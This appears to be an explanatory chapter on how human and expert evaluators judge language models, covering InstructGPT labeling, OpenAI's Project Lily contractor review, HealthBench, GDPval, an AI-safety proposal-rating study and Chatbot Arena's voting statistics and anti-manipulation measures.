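Evaluators saw a prompt and one output at a time. They scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. They then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, with ties encouraged. When collecting training data, OpenAI showed four to nine outputs per prompt. Ranking K outputs produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine yields 36 comparisons. These are much less informative than 36 separate judgments, because one person's misreading of the prompt can affect all of them.

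For the final evaluation, OpenAI instructed evaluators to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. An evaluator could prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. An evaluator judging answers to the tenant's question about a withheld deposit should therefore choose the accurate answer over a more helpful one with a legal error. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that evaluators consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

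When the same contractors produced the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first instead, so the priorities used to train InstructGPT differed from those used to evaluate it.

The researchers changed the instructions as problems appeared. At first they asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this made evaluators speculate about how someone might use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

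Good evaluators can also pass on a flaw in the instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length in reply to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told evaluators to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. All 19 contractors who answered a satisfaction survey said the instructions were clear. If the suspicion is right, the contractors understood and followed the instruction, and stricter screening would not have prevented the hedging.

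### Agreement inside and outside the team

The same people produced training data for InstructGPT and evaluated it, so the model might have learned just their tastes. To check this, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors. These held-out evaluators had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team.

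They also agreed with one another more often than the screened contractors did (77.3% versus 72.6% of the time). If ties are ignored, these percentages correspond to chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.55 and 0.45.

The result casts some doubt on the screening test, but it doesn't show that screening made agreement worse. The two InstructGPT groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, which could explain the gap. In the summarization project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85% depending on the evaluator and the pair. The screening also focused on sensitive content, which made up only part of the work. A fair test would have given both groups the same items and checked separately how well each spotted harmful outputs.

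In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the reward model depended on particular people. They divided the evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The reward models predicted the preferences of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Individual taste therefore had a modest effect within this workforce. Since the held-out evaluators came from the same vendors, neither experiment provides much evidence about people those vendors would not have recruited.

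### Whose preferences the team measured

Both projects ran voluntary, anonymous surveys of their contractors. The 2020 survey had 21 respondents and the 2022 survey had 19, so one person's answer shifts a result by about five percentage points.

| Share of respondents (%) | 2020 summarization | 2022 InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| American | 45 | 17 |
| Filipino | 30 | 22 |
| Bangladeshi | none listed | 22 |
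| Women | 62 | 44 |
| University degree | about 85 | about 89 |

About three-quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and none was 65 or older. The team was international and highly educated, and it worked almost entirely in English.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of contractors, who were doing a paid job under instructions from OpenAI. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the results, through the guide and their answers in the chat room, as did the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

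The paper adds that most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, to save money. Without a second judgment, the team couldn't see where contractors' values differed. Even where disagreements are visible, following the majority may be wrong. The paper suggests that when text mainly affects a minority group, the judgments of that group's members might deserve more weight.

### Project Lily

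*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media report based on leaked documents and real user prompts, describes OpenAI's current human review. Hundreds of contractors work on the project. Its aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic (less prone to flatter and agree with users) and stopping it from describing itself as if it were human. The project is separate from the safety reviews OpenAI has announced for conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone.

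A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. As in the 2020 project, the contractor has to write down an interpretation before judging. Here this probably helps to catch misread requests, since a reviewer can see whether a low rating came from a bad response or from a misunderstanding of the question.

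One of the guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. The definition alone doesn't settle which quality takes priority when they conflict. For example, a user who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan may find praise warmer than an accurate assessment. A project that aims to reduce sycophancy therefore needs a rule for such cases, like the one in the InstructGPT instructions.

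Above some prompts, contractors see a "user memories summary", which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and can include where they may live and other personal context. The InstructGPT contractors had to guess a stranger's intention from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that they could guess wrong. The summary gives reviewers more to go on, though it also makes the user easier to identify. For example, a reviewer who knows that a user is a nurse can better judge whether an answer about drug doses is too simple.

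The dashboard doesn't show usernames. OpenAI told 404 Media that before contractors see a conversation, it runs the text through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the model that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when context is limited, especially in short texts. According to a guide, contractors should escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise potential safety concerns. Escalation can only limit further exposure of personal information, because the contractor has already read it.

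The claims about Project Lily differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Contractors read, summarise and rate in three stages | Internal material seen by 404 Media |
| Some prompts come with a summary of the user's history | Material seen by 404 Media |
| OpenAI filters out personal data first | OpenAI's statement |
| The filter makes mistakes | OpenAI's website |
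| Hundreds of contractors do the work | 404 Media's reporting, with no named source |
| Users don't realise that people read their chats | The opinion of an anonymous person who works with the prompts |
| Outside reviewers read millions of conversations | An allegation in a lawsuit |

Outsiders can't inspect the leaked material, and Cox quotes none of the prompts, to protect the source. But OpenAI's statement about the filter confirms the central point, that contractors receive users' conversations. The anonymous worker's opinion about users is weaker evidence, though the prompts offer some support for it, since some users asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself.

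### The dispute over disclosure

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI pointed to a help page, but only after publication (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched on a setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a line saying that humans review some saved chats. Asking users to opt in gives them more control, but it can make the sample less representative if people with sensitive questions are less likely to agree.

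OpenAI took more visible steps to inform customers and protect their privacy when it built InstructGPT. The prompts came from customers trying out models in its Playground, a web page for developers. Whenever customers used an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it could use their data to train further models. The researchers excluded data from customers' finished products and removed personal information from the training prompts. Even so, customers who saw a notice about training may not have expected people to read their prompts.

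Constantin argues that European law makes OpenAI responsible for disclosure. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation collecting personal data must inform people before passing it on, even if the recipient can't identify them. On this reading, OpenAI must tell users about its contractors even if the contractors can't see usernames. The court was ruling on a different case, and the journalist applied the ruling to Project Lily.

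Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. They filed the suit on a Wednesday, apparently 16 September 2026, two days after 404 Media's report. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling.

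OpenAI's defence may depend on consent. In an earlier privacy suit, the company argued that a user had agreed to the alleged disclosures of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

### What changes with scale

OpenAI's early teams and Project Lily differ mainly in how much attention researchers can give each contractor. OpenAI was already using vendors in 2020. A monthly half-hour call with each contractor takes 20 hours a month for 40 people and 200 hours for 400, which is more than one full-time job. In a large workforce, vendor staff or senior contractors have to answer many of the questions, and they may interpret the guide differently. Project Lily has Slack channels, but it is unclear how often its contractors can reach the researchers who use their ratings.

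The summarization project shows why such contact is valuable. Evaluators of news summaries preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary. The researchers suspected a mistake, so they examined a sample of 143 judgments and read the evaluators' written explanations for the 20 in which the preference was strong. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The evaluators had good reasons for their choices, but a team that saw only the scores might have retrained them or thrown out their work.

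Project Lily's written critiques would allow the same kind of investigation, but with hundreds of contractors, researchers can read only a small sample or rely on software to sort the rest.

A larger workforce can judge more conversations, or have several people judge each one, which would reveal disagreements that the InstructGPT team mostly couldn't see. It can also cover more languages and specialist subjects. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked, and some used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they couldn't read. A company with hundreds of contractors could send such items to someone qualified, but only if it recruits for those skills and keeps track of who has them.

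## Professional experts as graders: HealthBench and GDPval

Ordinary evaluators can't judge some answers, however well they are trained. Someone with no medical background can tell whether an explanation of insulin is clear and kind, but may not know whether its advice about low blood sugar is safe. A practical test is whether a careful person with a search engine and reasonable time would reach the right verdict. If not, evaluators are likely to judge the answer by its form, as Mechanical Turk workers tended to do, and adding more evaluators won't help.

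The usual remedy is to hire people who do the work for a living. They can either write down in advance what a good answer must contain and let others do the checking, or read the finished answers and choose the better one. In 2025, OpenAI built a large benchmark (a standard set of test items for comparing models) around each approach. HealthBench uses the first for medical conversations, and GDPval uses the second for professional work in 44 occupations.

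### The physicians and criteria behind HealthBench

HealthBench tests a model by having it write the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark. OpenAI named participants in its May 2025 report, so outsiders can look them up. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* lists people at hospital groups such as UPMC in Pittsburgh and Mass General Brigham. Although a hospital post is good evidence that someone can treat patients, it is weaker evidence that they can write clear grading criteria.

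Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClinConsensus* how they checked that second skill for a similar Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases. Their largest team had 100 attending physicians from major hospitals, who trained on the guidelines and completed a pilot round before they wrote cases. Nineteen senior physicians then reviewed 10% to 30% of each author's cases in depth, depending on the quality of that author's work. They dropped any case still faulty after three revisions.

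Most of the HealthBench conversations are synthetic. OpenAI generated many with models, and people wrote others to expose models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each, with negative points for faults. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% how well the answer communicates.

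A model judge (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own tests) then decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score for one answer is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a woman with type 2 diabetes whose doctor wants her to start insulin. She is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Suppose two models answer her:

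| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 | met | met |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | met | not met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | met | met |
| Advises consulting a professional about doses | +4 | met | not met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | met | not met |
| Is too technical | −2 | not met | not met |
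| **Points** | 22 available | 14 | 11 |
| **Score** | | 0.64 | 0.50 |

A single answer can score below zero. For example, one that met only the first criterion and also fabricated information would get −3/22, or about −0.14, but the final average across conversations is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Answer A wins although it contains invented medical information, because its other merits outweigh the penalty. Zheng and colleagues tried to limit this kind of trade. Each of their cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer earns nothing until it meets 10 of them. An answer that meets s criteria gets:

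credit = max(0, s − 9) / 21

Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because physicians who wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases met 10.19 criteria on average. The threshold prevents a model from getting credit for a few scattered good points. But all 30 criteria count equally, so a dangerous omission lowers the score no more than a minor one, and they leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Reporting serious errors separately from the score would be sensible with either formula.

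The physicians' low marks are also a reason to be careful when comparing models with doctors. Physicians met only 34% of the criteria in *ClinConsensus*, and physicians working without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench. One likely reason is that doctors answer patients in a few useful sentences but are graded against rubrics in which doctors list everything worth mentioning. Such rubrics favor long answers, particularly when completeness is the largest category.

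OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' own queries. Each of its 525 cases has its own rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes the benchmark in a larger collection and reports a score adjusted for the answer's length. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI announced at the launch that GPT-5.4 had outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and web access.

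### Agreement among the physicians

OpenAI also had 186 of the physicians mark answers themselves, using 34 criteria that physicians had jointly validated. Their judgments show how consistently doctors apply the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 judgments, which cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. Nearly every pair had judgments from two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

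Physicians agreed in the remaining 77.5% of cases, but much of this agreement would be expected by chance because they marked a criterion as met 77% of the time. After correcting for chance, alpha is a little under 0.4. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model judge. OpenAI presumably got a different range because it calculated agreement in another way.

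Macro F1 is a better way to compare the model judge with the physicians because it averages accuracy scores for "met" and "not met", giving the two verdicts equal weight. A judge that marked everything as met would get about 0.43. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, and physicians compared with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The model judge therefore agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, though their own agreement was fairly low.

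Replacing strict or lenient physicians would hardly raise agreement between physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement changed by 0.06 percentage points.

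Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when neither was uncertain. Organisers can repair items with missing information, such as the one about the tenant who names no country, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may be because individual physicians mark inconsistently, but nobody marked the same case twice, so how much can't be measured from the data.

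### Whole deliverables in GDPval

Professional work is harder to reduce to a list of criteria. A sales forecast can contain every required figure and still be too confusing to use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore had professionals compare complete pieces of work.

To create the tasks, OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in their occupation (14 on average) and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set. The interview and background check help confirm that people are who they claim to be. The training and quiz matter because even a senior accountant can misunderstand what a project requires.

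The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and the deliverable that the professional produced. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI's models flagged possible faults, such as a task that seemed too simple, but the experts decided what to change. At least three people, and five on average, then reviewed each task. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the task's writer until it was good enough.

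Even several rounds of expert review can miss serious faults, so items that good models keep failing are worth reviewing again. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each candidate problem. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose those problems because a strong model had struggled with them, so the rate for the whole set could be much lower, but the roughly 82 faulty problems are still 16% of the 500.

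OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for the GDPval comparisons. Evaluators from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing. The main result was how often a model's work beat or tied with the human professional's. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three evaluators judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person at an hour each.

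To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score (H) of 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A win and a tie therefore count as half agreement. By this measure, two evaluators agreed 70.8% of the time, and an evaluator and OpenAI's automated grader agreed 65.7%. Choosing winners by coin toss would give 50%, so the experts were well above chance but far from unanimous. Patwardhan and colleagues considered Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because the scores only have an order, although there is a version of alpha for ordered scores. The automated grader, a model judge based on GPT-5, agreed less with people about the work of strong OpenAI models. OpenAI excluded 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably, and it still recommends human experts.

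### Style, severity and later criticism

The evaluators didn't know which model had produced a deliverable, but they could sometimes guess. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the text alone, since editing it would have changed what the evaluators were judging.

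Appearance may also have affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the human's. It did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy. Evaluators who cared less about layout might have put GPT-5 ahead. In a separate experiment, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work, mostly its formatting, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Some of that improvement is legitimate, because a client can't use a report with unreadable pages. But a win rate alone doesn't show whether evaluators noticed errors such as a wrong total in a well-formatted spreadsheet.

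Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about how the GDPval evaluators made their comparisons, or whether anything encouraged them to think like a paying customer. The organisers of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from freelance projects, tell evaluators to take the perspective of a reasonable client. This instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't specify which faults a reasonable client would forgive.

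A win rate also counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked other experts to rate a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the first evaluator and preferred GPT-5's version. These ratings are probably more informative than the win rate for a company deciding whether to use a model.

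The tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now do with hindsight. The human deliverables are becoming easier for models to match, too. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat them 74% of the time.

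Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a version called GDPval-AA on the public tasks. It leaves out the human deliverables and human evaluators, and a model judge chooses between two models' outputs, so its results aren't the verdicts of professionals, despite the shared name. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick criticised the second version for relying on AI judges and for an unclear human rating.

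### Experts judging research proposals

Experts may agree even less when nobody can yet know the right answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged 135 research proposals that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each set of three proposals was read by four researchers, who scored every proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

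Baig and colleagues counted how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so persuasion within a pair couldn't raise the figure. Random preferences would match about half the time.

| Agreement with the other pair | All preferences | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

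Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where researchers were strongly confident afterwards, with agreement rising from 59% to 68%. That gain is uncertain because the group includes only 65 of 353 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these 92 preferences. Because these are the clearest cases, the original 53% is a better guide to the agreement a team should expect from an unfiltered panel.

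The recorded discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed:

| Reason | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
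| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The two largest categories are disagreements that competent people can have after careful reading. Misreading comes from inattention, which years of experience don't prevent. Haste may have contributed, since the schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion. More time would probably catch some misreadings, but the GDPval evaluators spent over an hour on each comparison and still often disagreed.

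### Choosing between criteria and comparison

A rubric takes a lot of expert time at the start and very little afterwards. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a physician needed 8 to 16 hours to write each *ClinConsensus* case, and independent review took another 2 to 4. A model judge can then apply the criteria to any number of new models. In GDPval, each new model requires nine comparisons per task, or more than nine hours of expert time. By the second or third model, the comparisons alone have taken more hours per task than writing and reviewing a *ClinConsensus* case. This is only a rough guide, because GDPval deliverables take much longer to read than a medical answer, and professionals had to write the GDPval tasks too.

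Fixed criteria also make scores easier to repeat, as long as the judge and the software stay the same. When Inspect Evals ran HealthBench with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper. But o3 scored about 0.51 on a sample of 250 conversations, compared with OpenAI's 0.60. On a sample of the hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21 instead of 0.02. Sampling alone cannot explain gaps this large. The change of judge is a plausible cause, though the model settings may also have differed.

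A rubric is weak where its authors failed to anticipate what models would write. Suppose the answer about insulin also told the woman to keep her spare supply in the freezer, which would ruin it. Only the criterion on fabricated information could cover this error, and a judge might reasonably decide that bad storage advice is not fabrication. A physician who read the whole answer carefully would reject it. A rubric also gives no points for a useful warning that its authors didn't think to list.

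A team could combine the two methods by scoring every new model against the rubric and having experts compare a small sample of complete answers and explain their choices in writing. When the experts mention a fault or merit that no criterion covers, the team can add a criterion for it. This changes the scale, so the team would have to keep older models' answers and rescore them before comparing them with newer ones.

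## Volunteers and sampled panels: Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE

Professional training doesn't make someone a better judge of which chatbot the public would rather use. To measure public preference, an organiser can open a website and count visitors' votes, or recruit a panel that resembles a chosen population. Chatbot Arena uses the first method and has become one of the best-known rankings of language models. HUMAINE, a study by the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, recruited a panel and found that people of different ages rank the models differently.

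### How volunteers vote

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, now renamed Arena. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The voters are volunteers who get free use of leading models in return.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes Arena's voting procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the ranking, which limits voting by reputation.

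The site chooses the two models at random, but not always with equal chances. The rules in LMArena (2025) gave the ten highest-rated models three times the standard selection weight to make the site more pleasant to use. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives public models equal chances, with some adjustments. When it calculates ratings, Arena gives less weight to votes on models that appear often.

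The side on which an answer appears can also affect the vote (position bias). If every model appears equally often on each side, this bias favours none of them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the company began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and found that voters in these chats favoured the left-hand answer and models from the developer whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation to remove the effect.

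### From votes to ratings

Arena ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a strength, β, and assumes that the probability of one beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 decisive votes against B. The odds are 64 to 36, and the strength gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.58. Ratings are easier to read on the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

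gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

That makes A's lead about 100 points. Ties need an extra rule, and a common one counts each tie as half a win for each model.

If B wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, it leads C by about 70 points. Adding the two gaps puts A 170 points ahead of C and predicts that A would win 73% of their votes, even though voters have never compared the two. With hundreds of models, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The method assumes that one number can describe a model. If A writes better poems and C writes better code, the prediction could be wrong for both kinds of prompt.

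More votes make the estimated gap more precise. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead over B runs from about 29 to 171 points. With 1,000 votes in the same proportions, it runs from about 78 to 122. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. It also publishes a "rank spread", the range of places a model could plausibly hold. The best place in that range is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above the model's own.

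These ratings show how models compare, and comparisons seem more stable over time than judgments of whether an answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. The same voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023.

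The data contained no prompt text, so harder questions may explain part of the rise in "both are bad" votes. But the rise persisted among easy prompts and when the researchers controlled for difficulty labels, so rising expectations are the more likely cause. Teams that use pointwise scores should therefore be careful comparing this year's scores with last year's. They can have evaluators rejudge some old, unchanged outputs and use the shift in those scores to correct the rest. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, a model's average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19.

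### Adjusting for length and formatting

A model can also win votes by writing longer answers or using more headings and bold type. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site adjusts for this. They measure the difference in length relative to the total:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a z of about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. The calculation then includes z alongside the models' strengths:

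P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

The computer estimates γ, the effect of length, from the votes. If γ were 1.2, a model whose answers were always twice as long as an equally strong rival's would win about 60% of the votes. This would put its rating 70 points above its rival's, but the adjustment would remove that gap.

The researchers added similar terms for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. In late August 2025, Arena made unadjusted ratings the default on its new leaderboard for search tools because it had found that style affected those votes differently.

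The adjustment can also remove deserved credit. An answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, and voters may prefer it for the explanation. The votes alone can't separate a preference for the explanation from a preference for length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and propose randomised trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

### Three kinds of poor vote

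Arena's volunteers take no qualification quiz and lose nothing by voting carelessly. Honeypot items would be hard to add because the volunteers write their own prompts, which have no prepared answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) distinguish three kinds of vote that could make the ranking unreliable. Apathetic votes come from people who click at random to get on with their chat, adversarial votes from people trying to promote a particular model, and arbitrary votes from people who do their best with a question that has no clearly better answer.

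To estimate the effect of apathy, the researchers took 55,000 public votes on 64 models and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They replaced a percentage of the votes with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
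| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Chance probably explains much of this. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps but shouldn't systematically change the order. In the earlier example, A's share would fall from 64% to 62.6% and its lead from 100 points to about 89. But the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so each had fairly few votes, and when ratings are close, a small change can move a model several places. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real voters are apathetic.

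Adversarial votes do more damage because they all push in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, and each rose by at least four places when 10% of votes were rigged in its favour.

To study arbitrary votes, they recruited four computer science undergraduates with a strong interest in the field. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five aspects including reasoning and writing style. Although the students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for help, their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

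If careful people disagree this much, a site can't identify careless voters just by checking who disagrees with the majority. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models instead, since individual preferences tend to converge over many votes. This works only for people who vote often. They also suggest asking for a written reason, which would discourage random clicking but probably put off some honest volunteers too. They think even arbitrary votes can be informative, because an even split can show that two models are about equally good.

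### Deliberate manipulation

Two studies used simulations built on past votes to estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with the site's operators, found that it would take roughly a thousand if the site had no bot protection or similar defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred could be enough. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because someone who can recognise a model's answers can still vote for it. At the time of the first study, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking.

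The site already had several defences, including automated bot checks and a daily limit on votes from each network address. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless got automated votes past the bot checks in October 2024, casting only ties to avoid helping any model. The operators have since added more filters:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Stronger filtering of votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes) |
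| July 2025 | Stricter limits on votes from very common prompts (removes about 10% of votes) |
| September 2025 | Removal of votes by people with statistically unusual voting patterns |

The September filter targets the random clicking that Zhao and colleagues described. In its announcement, Arena did not report how many votes the filter removes or how many honest voters it catches by mistake.

### Private testing by developers

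Developers can also gain an advantage within the rules. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names, and the public ranking includes only the models they later release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and releases the top scorer benefits partly from luck, because the top score is likely to be an overestimate. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

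The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

| Criticism by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few companies test many variants privately | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could take part | Developers can test several variants, as capacity allows |
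| Choosing the best variant inflates its score | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes | Scores from private tests stay "preliminary" until the released model has enough new votes |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data | The site showed the best models more often to improve users' experience | Chances are typically equal, with adjustments |
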